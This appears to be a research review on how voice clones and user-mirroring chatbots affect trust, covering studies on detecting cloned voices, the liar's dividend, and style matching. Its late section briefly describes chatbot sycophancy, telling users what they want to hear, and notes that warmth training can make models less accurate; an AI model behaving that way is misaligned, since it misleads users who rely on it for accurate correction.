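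The designed voice is a better comparison, and the clone did no better than it. Participants thought the clone suited the robot less well (3.00 out of 5, against 4.00 for the designed voice) but liked it just as much, so resemblance might have made up for the poorer fit. It doesn't seem to have done so by making the robot feel more familiar, since the familiarity scores were nearly the same (2.70 for the clone and 2.66 for the designed voice). The clone didn't make the robot seem more human either.

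Shimizu and colleagues looked for the point at which people stop recognising a voice as their own. For each participant, they made a series of voices that changed in 1% steps from the participant's voice to that of a demographically similar stranger. The 21 participants, aged 18 to 64, heard these in random order, mixed with real recordings of themselves and others, and rated how much each sounded like their own voice. On average, they stopped hearing the voice as their own when it was 35.2% of the way to the stranger's, with a margin of error from 31.4% to 38.1%. Older participants tolerated more change, although with so few people this result only just reached statistical significance.

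These percentages describe positions between two voices in a network's internal representation, so a voice 35% of the way along may not sound 35% different. Still, there seems to be a range of voices that listeners no longer recognise as their own, even though these voices remain much closer to their own than to the stranger's. The range is probably wider in everyday life, because people in the experiment were listening for their own voice and the robot's users were not. Shimizu and colleagues asked about recognition, not trust, so it is unknown whether listeners would also trust a blended voice more.

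Listeners may notice a likeness to their own voice to some extent without reporting it. Jaggy and colleagues suggest that people may hesitate to call a voice similar to theirs because they like to think of themselves as unique, or because they know their own voice so well that small differences stand out. Either would lead researchers to underestimate how much people notice. On balance, the evidence suggests that listeners can like a voice without recognising themselves in it, but it is much less clear that they like it because it resembles their own.

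### When the copy is too close

Many people dislike hearing themselves on a recording. When they speak, some of the sound reaches their ears through the skull, and a microphone doesn't capture that part. A clone made from a recording therefore copies the voice other people hear, which may sound slightly wrong to the speaker.

*From Voice to Self*, a theoretical article from 2026, argues that psychologists have too often treated a person's own voice only as something heard. It divides how people perceive their own voice into five parts: hearing, control of the speech muscles, memory, combining information from different senses, and sense of identity. By this account, a clone of someone's voice could match the sound perfectly and still feel foreign to them, because they hear the words without having moved their mouth to say them.

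All participants in the *VoiceMorph* experiment were uncomfortable with having their voices manipulated. They also took longest to respond to clones of their own voice, which may be a sign of uncertainty rather than dislike. The robot's users were mostly happy with their clones and described them as warm and pleasant, although one person who recognised the voice called it "a bit eerie". The difference may be due to what people knew. Shimizu and colleagues asked the *VoiceMorph* participants for their reactions in an interview that also revealed the experiment's purpose, whereas most of the robot's users hadn't recognised the voice they were describing. People may object more to the idea of somebody cloning their voice than to the sound of the clone.

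A stronger prediction comes from the uncanny valley, the theory that something almost human is more unsettling than something obviously artificial. If the theory applies to a listener's own voice, trust should rise with similarity and then drop as the copy becomes nearly perfect. None of these experiments tested this, and neither the German strangers' voices nor the telephone clones in the trust game were close enough to a perfect copy to reveal a drop. Voices that change in 1% steps would be ideal for such a test if researchers asked listeners how much they trusted each one. Even if the drop exists, it may not protect anyone, because a designer could blend the customer's voice with someone else's to keep it from becoming similar enough to be unsettling.

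### Gender and age

A much cruder match than a clone may be enough to raise trust. *Sound familiar?* (2025), a news article from the University of Michigan School of Information, describes an online study of more than 300 American drivers. They watched six short videos of a self-driving car while its voice explained what it was doing, and rated their trust in the car after each one. The researchers separated cognitive trust, the belief that the car is capable and reliable, from affective trust, an emotional bond with it. Drivers reported more of both when the voice matched their gender. A match in age mainly affected the emotional kind.

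The gender result depended on stereotypes. A voice that matched the driver's gender but went against traditional gender roles mainly raised emotional trust and did little for the driver's confidence in the car's abilities. *Artificial intelligence voice gender, gender role congruity, and trust in automated vehicles* (Zhang, Yang and Robert, 2025) also reports that the effect of a gender match varies with how well the voice fits such roles. Similarity attraction alone doesn't predict this. Listeners also seem to judge the car's competence partly by their views about what sort of person should be doing the job.

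The researchers matched the cars' voices to drivers by category and did not imitate any individual. A company could do the same by choosing from a menu of generic synthetic voices. Participants only watched videos, so their ratings show how they felt about the car, not whether they would let it drive them.

Gender can't explain everything, since the German listeners preferred similar voices even among speakers of their own gender. To test whether likeness matters beyond such shared categories, researchers would need to compare a clone of the listener's voice with a clone of a stranger's, matched for gender, age and accent and made with the same software. If listeners trusted the two equally, a company wouldn't need a recording of the customer's voice, and rules about cloning would do little to stop it from using the technique.

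## How convincing clones of other people are

A clone of a daughter's or a manager's voice has to sound human and like that particular person, whereas a clone of the listener's own voice only has to appeal to the listener. Even if the clone is convincing in both ways, the listener may not trust it. Researchers have mostly tested humanness, resemblance to the speaker and trust separately, using listeners who had never heard the speaker before.

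### Whether a clone sounds human

For *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) used recordings of 40 people reading sentences aloud. They cloned each voice from about four minutes of speech with ElevenLabs' instant cloning service. They also made 40 generic synthetic voices of the same genders and accents with another ElevenLabs tool. They ran the experiments in October 2024, so the results reflect the commercial technology of that time.

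One group of 50 British listeners heard the real voices mixed with the clones and had to say whether each was human or AI-generated. They judged the clones human 58% of the time and the real voices 62% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. A second group of 50 heard the same real recordings mixed with the generic voices. They judged the generic voices human 41% of the time and the real ones 81%.

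Listeners in the two experiments heard the same real recordings, but judged them human far more often alongside generic voices than alongside clones. Lavan and colleagues think obvious fakes make real speech sound more real by contrast, while good clones make listeners doubt their judgment. The 41% for generic voices and the 58% for clones may therefore not be comparable, so the team played all three kinds of voice to another 50 people. These listeners judged 72% of the real voices, 70% of the clones and 39% of the generic voices human.

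The team had been looking for an effect that other researchers have found with faces, where people judge AI-generated portraits to be real more often than photographs of real people. On average, listeners did not judge cloned voices to be real more often than real ones, although some clones sounded more real than the person they copied.

The team cleaned every clip, real or synthetic, by removing breaths, background noise and hesitations. They also regenerated any clone that had obvious glitches, as a fraudster might. But the cleaning may have removed some of what makes real speech sound human, which would have made the clones harder to distinguish from real speech.

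Listeners did better in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), which also used ElevenLabs clones from 2024. The 300 listeners correctly identified 67.4% of real clips and 60.8% of clones. The researchers made each clone from a speaker's answers to just two prompts and left in the breaths and "ums". Either choice could explain why these clones were easier to spot.

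### Sensitivity and response bias

The percentage of correct answers depends partly on how well people hear the difference between real and cloned voices and partly on how readily they answer "fake". Someone who calls every clip fake will catch every clone, even if they can't hear any difference. Psychologists use signal detection theory to measure these two factors separately.

Let H be the share of real clips that listeners call real, and F the share of fake clips that they call real. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about -1. Then

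sensitivity: d' = z(H) − z(F)

response bias: c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

A d' of zero means listeners can't tell real from fake, and higher values mean they can tell more reliably. A positive c means they lean towards answering "fake", and a negative c means they lean towards "real".

These formulas can be applied to figures from *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), which describes an online game in which 1,768 people judged whether clips were real or fake, one at a time, and learned the right answer after each. About half the clips were real, and the rest came from 138 speech systems. A 2021 version of the game had 472 players and used 13 systems from a 2019 collection. Between the two versions, accuracy on fake clips fell slightly, from 72.9% to 71.2%, while accuracy on real clips fell from 72.7% to 64.1%.

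Players in 2021 therefore called 27.1% of the fakes real, and players in 2026 called 28.8% of them real. This gives

2021: d' = z(0.727) − z(0.271) = 0.60 + 0.61 = 1.21

2026: d' = z(0.641) − z(0.288) = 0.36 + 0.56 = 0.92

The bias, c, was almost exactly zero in 2021 and about 0.10 in 2026, a slight lean towards "fake".

The calculation suggests that people have become both worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech and more suspicious of every clip, whereas Müller and Choong conclude that only suspicion has increased. Suspicious people catch more fakes but also reject more real clips. If players had only become more suspicious, with sensitivity still at 1.21, they would have caught about 80% of the fakes, but they caught 71%. The fakes seem to have become harder to detect, and the extra suspicion roughly made up for this while leading players to reject more real clips.

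Some of the real clips may also have sounded stranger in 2026, because two of the three collections they came from did not exist in 2021. The players were volunteers in a game about spotting fakes, so they may be warier than most people. Lavan's listeners, by contrast, tended to judge voices as real when they heard a mix of clones and real voices (response bias c = -0.29). The public could plausibly be growing more suspicious of recorded speech, but two online games aren't enough to establish that.

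Detection rates also differed widely between systems, even though the average for fakes was stable. Players caught 76.8% of the fakes from one recent family of open models and 75.4% of those from older systems similar to the 2018 design. They caught only 65.9% of fakes from systems that treat speech the way a language model treats text, as VALL-E does, and 61.3% of those from commercial services. A fraudster today would probably use one of the last two kinds.

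### Why suspicion of real speech does harm

Half the clips in the game were fake, but most phone calls are genuine. Suppose that one call in 100 uses a clone, and that someone judges calls as accurately as the players did in 2026. Out of 10,000 calls, 100 would be fake, and the person would suspect 71 of them, along with about 3,550 of the 9,900 genuine calls. Only about 2% of the calls they suspected would be fake.

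People are less wary than this on the phone, where the caller's number and the conversation give other clues. But the example does show that greater suspicion can harm people whose voices are real. A father who has heard about voice cloning might hang up on a daughter who really has had an accident. Müller and Choong are also concerned about courts and journalists, who rely on recordings as evidence. If people routinely doubt genuine recordings, a politician caught on tape can say that the tape is fake. Researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend, and it can exist even if nobody has cloned a voice.

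Warnings about voice cloning could make this worse if they only teach people to doubt what they hear. Müller and Choong recommend that public campaigns both address excessive suspicion and teach people to detect fakes.

### Practice, confidence and distraction

Practice helped a little in the online game. Players got 67.0% of clips right in their first five rounds, while those who had played more than 15 rounds got 71.0% right. Accuracy stopped improving after about 20 rounds. Most players had stopped playing by then, and the ones who stayed may have been better to begin with.

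Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, played Lavan's clips to 172 people aged 18 to 30, who could hear each one only once. They judged 54% correctly, with an average d' of 0.20. There was no statistically significant link between how well they spotted AI-generated voices and how well they spotted AI-generated faces. Their confidence in an answer was a poor guide to whether it was right, although it was of some use with faces. Feeling sure that a caller is real is therefore weak evidence that they are.

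Participants who said they had paid attention to breathing were slightly more accurate, even though Lavan and colleagues had removed the breaths from the clips. The researchers tested eight such cues, so one of them could easily have stood out by chance.

People often listen while doing something else. Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026), in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, tested whether this makes cloned voices harder to detect. They cloned four well-known British and American newsreaders with TorToise, an open-source program first released in 2022, using at least an hour of audio for each. Thirty people judged real and cloned clips, sometimes while watching a stream of digits and pressing a button whenever a 3 followed a 1. They were right 68% of the time without the digit task and 66% of the time with it, a difference that could easily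 be due to chance.

The digits may not have been distracting enough. Only 11 of the 30 participants found the task easier without them, and six found it harder. With so few people, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect. Its results are weak evidence about someone frightened by what a caller is telling them, because fear is a different kind of mental burden.

Participants did better, at 75%, when the clips accompanied news footage that didn't show the speaker. Gohsen and colleagues suggest that a second stimulus may help some people concentrate. But participants always saw the footage last, after practicing on 48 clips of the same four voices, and each person saw only eight videos. Their performance didn't improve significantly between the first and second halves of the earlier test, which makes practice a somewhat less likely explanation.

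Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, varied what people were told about recordings. In December 2025, they asked 47 Americans to act as moderators for a social media platform and mark any parts of each clip that sounded artificial. The clips were real, fully synthetic or a mixture, and the synthetic speech came from five open models and ElevenLabs. Half the participants read that the audio came from a promising new technology, and half that it came from someone attacking the platform. The researchers also showed participants pleasant or unpleasant pictures, and labelled a random half of the clips as from a "verified source".

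None of this had a reliable effect on accuracy by itself. The label did seem to change how people worked, since they spent about half a minute less on clips that had it. But participants already knew they were looking for fakes, which may have made them pay more attention to the sound than to anything else. A reassuring label could have more influence on someone with no reason to be suspicious.

Participants marked only 8.3% of the fully synthetic speech, compared with 3.6% of the speech in real clips. These figures measure how much of the audio participants marked, not how many participants had doubts, so someone who suspected a whole clip but flagged it only once would barely raise the percentage. When the researchers combined everyone's marks, they classed all five fully synthetic clips as partly synthetic, so listeners had noticed something. In the mixed clips, participants marked a larger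 share of the synthetic speech, 29.3%, probably because they could compare it with real speech they had heard a moment earlier.

The table compares the experiments in which people judged single clips as real or fake. Lavan's and Ivory's teams calculated d' for each listener and averaged the results. The other d' values are calculated from the overall percentages, so small differences between rows mean little.

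| Experiment | Synthetic speech | Real speech judged real | Synthetic speech judged real | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Choong, 2021 game | 13 systems from a 2019 collection | 73% | 27% | 1.21 |
| Müller and Choong, 2026 game | 138 systems, old and new | 64% | 29% | 0.92 |
| Gohsen and colleagues, without video | TorToise, first released in 2022 | 70% | 37% | 0.86 |
| Barrington and colleagues | ElevenLabs clones, 2024 | 67% | 39% | 0.73 |
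| Ivory and colleagues | Lavan's ElevenLabs clones, 2024 | 56% | 49% | 0.20 |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones and real voices only | ElevenLabs clones, October 2024 | 62% | 58% | 0.10 |

Sensitivity is lowest for the commercial clones of 2024, especially the cleaned-up ones. The table includes no clones from the newest systems, such as Qwen3-TTS or Fish Audio's model, whose clones may be even harder to detect. Listeners in every experiment in the table were also warned that some voices would be fake. People who answer the phone get no such warning, so they would presumably do worse. Experiments with staged scam calls come closer to their situation.

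### Whether a clone sounds like the right person

An impostor needs a cloned voice to sound like a specific person as well as sound human. Barrington and colleagues tested this resemblance with a separate group of 304 listeners, who heard two clips in a row and said whether the same person was speaking. The clips contained different words, and the researchers didn't mention that some of the voices might be artificial.

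When listeners heard a real clip and a clone of the same speaker, they said the two were the same person about 80% of the time. The typical listener did so for 83.3% of these pairs, compared with 100% of pairs with two real clips of one speaker. When the clips came from a speaker and the person in the collection with the most similar voiceprint, the typical listener judged only 11.1% of pairs to be the same person, so listeners were not simply answering "same" every time.

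Clones were much closer to their originals than the nearest real stranger was, but people could still sometimes hear a difference. About 59% of listeners accepted every pair of real clips from one speaker, while only 27% accepted every pair that included a clone.

In one way, the test was easier than recognising a caller, because listeners had just heard the real voice. But the voices were strangers', and listeners could learn little about them from a few seconds of speech. A brother knows how his sister laughs, which words she stresses and how she says his name. Lavan and colleagues point out that people have detailed and reliable memories of the voices they know well, so a clone of her voice that fools a stranger might not fool him.

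The evidence on familiar voices is thin and inconsistent. López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese*, played real and cloned clips of Spanish celebrities to 28 Spanish listeners. They made the clones from one to two minutes of audio, using a version of ElevenLabs' software that Lavan's team also used. Listeners got 76.7% right when they knew the celebrity's voice and 73.9% when they didn't, which was not a significant difference. The same paper cites an earlier survey of 200 people in which accuracy was about 50% for unfamiliar voices and about 80% for familiar ones. Gohsen and colleagues describe a German experiment in which people who knew a university professor recognised a clone of the professor's voice as fake only 37% of the time.

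These studies used different software and tested different kinds of familiarity, and knowing a singer from television is not much like knowing a sister. Participants also judged whether a voice was real, whereas someone answering the phone is more likely to wonder who is calling. No participant had to decide whether a cloned voice belonged to a close relative without first being told about fakes.

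The way a clone speaks may reveal it more than the sound of its voice. López-Jareño's listeners correctly judged 66.0% of clips from interviews but only 55.1% of clips from audiobooks. The researchers think current systems are poor at reproducing the hesitations and unfinished words of spontaneous speech. Accuracy was also close to chance, at 55.2%, for clips in Japanese, which most of the listeners did not speak at all.

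An earlier preprint of the Berkeley paper (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2024) reports a small follow-up with 30 people. Longer clips were somewhat easier to judge. Unscripted speech also seemed easier, but that difference was not significant. The researchers suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking by asking open-ended questions. They advise against relying on background noise, which participants often mentioned as a clue but which had no clear connection with accuracy.

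Keeping a caller talking is reasonable advice, but it may not stay useful for long. The clones in these experiments read out prepared text. A system that writes its own replies can add hesitations, and cloning software has improved since 2024. A long conversation may help more by giving the caller a chance to get a fact wrong.

### Whether people trust it

Lavan's listeners rated how trustworthy each voice sounded, from 0 to 100, before they learned that any of the voices were artificial. In one experiment, generic synthetic voices averaged 57.9 and real voices 53.8, a small but significant difference. In the other, clones averaged 58.9 and real voices 57.1, a difference that was not significant. Earlier studies had mostly found that people rated synthetic voices less favourably than human ones, perhaps because the synthetic voices sounded less natural.

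Listeners rated the generic voices as more trustworthy than real ones, even though they later judged most of the generic voices to be AI-generated. A voice apparently does not have to sound human to sound trustworthy, at least when listeners have not been asked whether it is human. A company that wants a trustworthy-sounding assistant may gain nothing by copying a real person.

Listeners also rated both kinds of synthetic voice as more dominant than real ones. The gap was large for generic voices (58.1 against 40.4) and smaller for clones (49.4 against 44.0). Sounding dominant might help a caller pretending to be a manager, but the experiment measured first impressions of a single sentence, not whether anyone would follow an order.

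Strangers and friends seem to respond differently to the same clone. For *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan (2025) recorded pairs of people who knew each other and cloned their voices with then-leading technology. Then 47 of these people rated recordings and clones of themselves and their friend, and 47 strangers rated the same voices. The strangers tended to rate the clones higher than the recordings. People who knew the voices rated the clones lower than the recordings, or about the same, on trustworthiness, attractiveness and competence.

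The friends rated a clone higher on every trait, including trustworthiness, the more it sounded to them like the real person. This fits the idea that people trust a familiar voice because they trust the person it belongs to, and that they trust a poor copy less. But the researchers did not vary the quality of the clones at random, so people may also have found a clone more accurate because they liked how it sounded. The participants tended to prefer their friend's voice to their own, so a voice's appeal doesn't depend only on how much it resembles the listener's.

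Rosi and colleagues suggest that strangers prefer clones because cloning software smooths out unusual accents and ways of speaking, which brings a voice closer to what most people like. This explanation relies on the disputed idea that listeners favour typical voices. An April 2026 study by Patti Adank and Han Wang also gives some reason to doubt that cloning smooths out accents, since their listeners thought the clones had slightly stronger regional accents than the originals.

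To test how easily people understand voice clones, Adank and Wang used ElevenLabs to clone ten English speakers from nearly six minutes of audio each, Dolan (2026) reports in *AI voice clones are easier to understand in noisy environments*. Eighty listeners heard sentences over steady background noise and typed what they heard. They got 67.5% of the words right when a clone was speaking and 54.1% when it was the real person. The advantage was about the same at all four noise levels. According to AIP Publishing, which publishes the journal, clones were also easier to understand in every repetition of the experiment, including tests with elderly listeners, with Americans and with a filter that imitates a cochlear implant.

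The researchers had expected the opposite and still don't know the cause. One clue is that the clones lacked the tiny irregularities in pitch and loudness of natural speech. A steadier voice may be more pleasant and easier to separate from noise. Jaggy and colleagues similarly proposed that blended voices may be attractive because they sound cleaner. Strangers might therefore prefer clones because they sound smoother, not because they sound more typical.

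The smoothness may also give clones away. When Adank and Wang's listeners heard the same sentence from a clone and from the real speaker, they picked out the human 70.4% of the time. Comparing two clips is easier than judging one, though, and people on the phone can't make that comparison. On a poor line, where both voices lose detail, the clone might be easier to understand and its flaws harder to hear. No one has tested whether clearer speech also makes people trust a clone of someone else, although the clones of players' own voices in the trust game worked better when the audio was clearer.

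## Chatbots that imitate the user's writing or personality

A text chatbot can imitate its user's writing style or personality. Two recent experiments on this seem to contradict each other. In one, people were less satisfied with a chatbot that kept adjusting its style to theirs than with one that didn't. In the other, most people felt closer to a chatbot that mirrored their personality than to one with the opposite personality.

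### Why people who get on come to talk alike

People in conversation tend to pick up each other's words and grammar. *Why Are You Arguing With Me?* (Buckley McMahon, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from Leiden University, gives an example from a study of phone calls. The question "What time does your shop close?" got the answer "5 o'clock", while "At what time does your shop close?" got "At 5 o'clock".

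Communication accommodation theory, which the social psychologist Howard Giles developed, explains matching someone's style of speech as a way of managing relationships. Speakers move towards another person's style when they want approval or want to be understood, and away from it when they want to keep their distance, often without noticing. A rival theory involves no motive and holds that hearing a phrase makes it easier to produce the same phrase a moment later. If the first theory is right, a listener has some reason to take matching as a sign of goodwill, and a chatbot can fake that sign.

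People often respond well when others match their language. Buckley McMahon describes research by van Baaren and colleagues in which waitresses got bigger tips when they repeated orders exactly instead of paraphrasing them. *Language Style Matching in Large Language Models* (Durandard, Dhawan and Poibeau, 2025) cites evidence that colleagues with matching styles like each other more and that couples with matching styles have more stable relationships. Much of this evidence is correlational, so liking may cause the matching. According to Buckley McMahon, however, Niederhoffer and Pennebaker found in three experiments no significant link between style matching and how highly people rated a conversation, and in couples discussing a source of conflict, closer matching went with less positive emotion.

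### The language style matching formula

Most of this research measures style by function words, because people use them largely without thinking and in any conversation, whatever the topic. For one category of words, let p1 be the share of the first person's words that belong to it and p2 the share of the second person's. Then

language style matching = 1 − |p1 − p2| / (p1 + p2 + 0.0001)

The tiny number at the end prevents division by zero when neither person uses the category. Durandard and colleagues calculate the score for eight categories (personal pronouns, impersonal pronouns, articles, prepositions, conjunctions, auxiliary verbs, adverbs and negations) and average the results.

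If pronouns make up 12% of one person's words and 8% of the other's, the difference is 0.04 and the sum is 0.20, so the score is 1 − 0.04/0.2001, or about 0.80. Identical shares would give a score of 1, and a category only one person used would give a score near 0.

Rare words strongly affect the average. If one person's text is 14% prepositions and the other's is 13%, they score 0.96 for that category. The same one-point gap in negations, between 2% and 1%, gives a score of 0.67. A single "not" in a short message can therefore change the average noticeably.

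Human conversations usually score between 0.83 and 0.94, but ordinary texts that aren't part of a conversation score between about 0.75 and 0.88 when compared with each other, so the useful range is narrow. The formula also ignores slang, emojis, punctuation and sentence length, which a user would probably notice first.

### How closely language models match their users

Durandard and colleagues applied the formula to more than 50,000 real English conversations between people and chatbots. Average scores ranged from 0.63 to 0.72 depending on the model, well below the human range. The scores didn't rise as conversations went on, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. Models scored higher, around 0.80, when the researchers gave them an excerpt from a novel to continue.

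Part of the gap may come from what people use chatbots for. Someone who types a hurried request for a cover letter doesn't want a hurried cover letter, so a low score can be a sign of a good answer.

Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion from one of the same collections, a set of ChatGPT transcripts called WildChat. Blevins found that ChatGPT adapts to its users too much. The study measured responsiveness rather than overall similarity:

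convergence = P(reply uses the category, given that the message did) − P(reply uses the category)

For example, if half of a chatbot's replies contain a negation, but 71% of its replies to messages with a negation do, its score for negations is 0.21. ChatGPT's average score across nine categories of function words was 0.068 in English, while its users' average was 0.035. People talking to other people scored between 0.020 and 0.036. In all eight languages Blevins tested, the model followed its users more closely than they followed it.

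Both findings can be true, since a chatbot may have a strong style of its own, far from the user's, and still shift a little towards each message. Message length might also inflate Blevins's figures, because a long message tends to contain more kinds of words and may get a longer reply.

Models can match people more closely when they aren't acting as an assistant. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, had sixteen models take over one speaker's part in existing dialogues. The models often matched the other speaker's style more closely than the original human had. Models trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are, generally matched it less closely than models without that training. This suggests that training a model to be an assistant also makes its style more fixed. All the models in these three studies are now old, and newer ones may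 behave differently.

### How to make a model match more closely

Durandard and colleagues tried three ways to raise the score with one small model, Llama 3 8B. First, they instructed it to be sensitive, empathetic and supportive, traits that go with closer matching in people. Second, they explained the formula to it and asked for the highest possible score.

The third method changed how the model chose its words. A language model scores every possible next word or piece of a word, and those with higher scores are more likely to appear. Before each choice, the researchers' program checked how often the reply had used words from each category so far and compared that with a target. It then raised the scores of words from categories below target and lowered those from categories above it, making bigger adjustments for bigger gaps.

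| Method | Real user requests | Requests written by ChatGPT | Novel excerpts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special method | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Instruction to be empathetic | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Instruction explaining the formula | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Adjusted word scores | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.71 |

The adjustment worked best, but even with it, replies to real users stayed far below the level of human conversation. The adjustment also requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial chatbots don't have.

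Chatbots can copy more obvious features of a user's writing much more easily. *Generative Confidants* (2026), a study of people who turn to chatbots for emotional support, describes a user who began a message with "lol" and got a reply that began with "LOL". Other chatbots called users "mate" or "brother". In interviews, participants said they trusted a chatbot more when it followed their instructions about how to talk, though in that case they had asked for the style themselves.

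### A chatbot that kept adjusting its style

Brandt and Wang (2025), in *The Adaptation Paradox*, tested whether people like covert matching. In a preregistered experiment, 162 American adults chatted with a companion chatbot for ten minutes. For half of them, the chatbot followed a fixed instruction to be "helpful, friendly, and moderately formal". For the other half, before every reply, a program analysed the function words in the user's last five messages and used the result to give the chatbot a new instruction, such as to adopt a casual and social tone.

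Participants were more satisfied with the fixed chatbot than with the adaptive one, by about a third of a standard deviation, and found it more personal and more humanlike. They also thought it had adapted to them more, rating it 4.14 out of 5 on this measure, against 3.74 for the adaptive chatbot. The difference in trust narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056).

The experiment can't show that people dislike being imitated, because the two chatbots matched their users equally well on average. They differed only in how the matching changed over time. The fixed chatbot's score fell as the conversation went on, while the adaptive one's held steadier. The gap between their scores grew by about 0.006 per turn on a scale from 0 to 1, which users are unlikely to have noticed.

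Brandt and Wang suggest that the adaptive chatbot may have seemed to have no settled personality, because its instructions could change with every message. They describe this as a hypothesis for future research. Their survey asked participants whether the chatbot's style had been consistent, but they don't report how the answers compared.

Simpler explanations are possible. The fixed chatbot was always instructed to be friendly, whereas the other could become terse with a terse user. Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) found in *Mind the Style* that people were more satisfied with a friendly chatbot than with a direct one when neither imitated them. Frequently changing the instructions may also have made the replies worse, especially because the model, GPT-4.1-nano, was small.

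The results aren't very strong. Brandt and Wang tested seven outcomes, and none of the differences between the two styles would remain significant after a standard correction for that many tests. The finding about perceived adaptiveness was a separate check and is more solid (p = 0.003), though people who enjoyed a conversation may have rated the chatbot higher on everything.

The experiment also varied whether the chatbot had an avatar. Participants who designed the avatar themselves felt more rapport with the chatbot than those who picked a ready-made one, and the paper recommends visible choices like this over hidden imitation. But participants who designed an avatar didn't feel significantly more rapport than those whose chatbot had none.

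### A chatbot with the user's personality

Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues (2026) report three experiments in *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*. The third is the most relevant and the only one they registered in advance. In it, they gave 100 people a personality questionnaire and scored each of the Big Five traits from −2 to +2. Each participant then had two conversations with GPT-4.1. In one, the researchers told the model to write like someone with the participant's scores. In the other, they reversed the sign of every score, so a very outgoing and fairly kind person (+2 and +1) talked with a model playing a very withdrawn and fairly unkind one (−2 and −1).

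All 100 participants knew they were talking to an AI system, but the researchers asked them to judge whether they would get along with it if it were a real person. Sixty-four felt closer to the chatbot that mirrored them. The average difference was 0.57 standard deviations, a medium effect, and it was larger for people whose two chatbots differed more.

The preference for the mirroring chatbot is hard to interpret because the comparison was with its opposite. Most people would rather talk to someone kind than someone unkind, whatever they are like themselves. The mirroring chatbot sent more positive messages than its opposite, by a full standard deviation. Mainly agreeable and extraverted people preferred their mirror image, and for them the opposite was cold or withdrawn. A chatbot with a pleasant personality of its own might have done just as well, but the experiment didn't include one.

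The first two experiments are some evidence that similarity matters too. In the first, 89 people talked to an anxious chatbot and a calm one. On average they felt much closer to the calm one, but the more anxious they were, the closer they felt to the anxious one (a correlation of 0.30). The chatbots' pleasantness can't easily explain that correlation. In the second, with 97 people, more extraverted participants felt closer to an extraverted chatbot (0.28), but introverts didn't feel closer to an introverted one. People may respond to some shared traits and not others, perhaps because calm and introversion are harder to convey in a short chat.

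The researchers averaged six ratings into a score they called affiliation, which is also not quite a measure of liking. In two of the six, participants rated whether the chatbot seemed similar to them or different, and in a third, whether it felt distant. Someone could score high partly by noticing that the chatbot resembled them, which only shows that the model followed its instructions. None of the six ratings measured whether participants trusted the chatbot or believed anything it told them. Two of the researchers had fellowships from OneReach.ai, the company whose software ran the conversations, and a third advises it, although the paper states that funders had no role in the research.

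### Whether resemblance has to be stable

People may like a chatbot that resembles them consistently and dislike one that keeps changing, which would reconcile the two experiments. Castiello's team kept the chatbot's personality the same throughout each conversation. In their first two experiments, they also limited how much of the chat the model could see, so that it wouldn't drift towards the participant's language.

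The explanation is plausible, but neither experiment tests it. Brandt and Wang's fixed chatbot had a stable style that was not based on the user's, so its success is not evidence that stable resemblance helps. Castiello and colleagues compared a chatbot that consistently resembled the user with one that was consistently the opposite, so their experiment did not measure the effect of change. The studies also differed in what the chatbot copied, how participants compared the chatbots and what they rated.

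Other evidence counts somewhat against it. Blevins found that ChatGPT already shifts with each message, more than a person would, yet people still use it. A stable resemblance doesn't always help, either. *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025) compared a chatbot that used African American English with one that used standard American English. Speakers of African American English relied slightly more on the standard one (by 0.12 standard deviations). A similar comparison among speakers of queer slang found no significant difference. These chatbots copied how a group talks rather than how an individual does, and users might find that presumptuous.

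Researchers could test the effect of imitation directly by giving one group a chatbot that adapts to their own messages and another group a chatbot whose style changes just as often but follows a stranger's messages. If both chatbots did equally badly compared with one that has a fixed style, the problem would be the changing style rather than the imitation.

### Sharing a style and sharing an opinion

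Imitating a user is different from sycophancy, which is AI researchers' term for the habit of telling users what they want to hear. A chatbot can copy a user's writing style while disagreeing with their views, or agree with them in a completely different style. The distinction matters because agreement alone might make a chatbot likeable.

Castiello's results could partly reflect chatbots agreeing with their users. A chatbot that mirrors an agreeable person is itself agreeable, so it probably contradicts its user less than a disagreeable one would. Function words may also express opinions. ChatGPT matched its users most closely in their use of negations, perhaps because a chatbot that agrees with "I don't think this works" often uses "don't" or "not" itself.

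*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) cites research showing that training a model to sound warmer can make it less accurate and more sycophantic. A company that wanted only a friendlier style might therefore get a chatbot that is worse at correcting its users' mistakes.

### Whether people change their minds

Buckley McMahon's thesis tests the effect of writing style separately from the effect of agreement, because both of its chatbots always argued against the participant. Twenty people, mostly students and acquaintances, each had six short debates on questions such as whether 21 should be the legal driving age. In three of the debates, one chatbot tried to write like the participant, and in the other three, the second chatbot tried not to. Before and after each debate, participants rated their agreement with the statement being debated from 0 to 100.

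Participants moved towards the chatbot's position by an average of 5.7 points when it matched their style and 7.2 when it didn't, a difference easily explained by chance (p = 0.97). They trusted the matching chatbot slightly more, rating it 3.08 out of 5 against 2.79, but this difference wasn't significant either. The experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed a real effect in either direction.

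The chatbots also differed less in style than intended. Buckley McMahon asked for matching scores of 0.80 and 0.25 but got 0.58 and 0.52, though the matching chatbot repeated far more of the participant's own words. Participants found its arguments easier to understand, but having to repeat their words may have left it less room to make a good case. The other chatbot could adopt the persona of an analyst or a policy adviser, which may have made it sound more expert.

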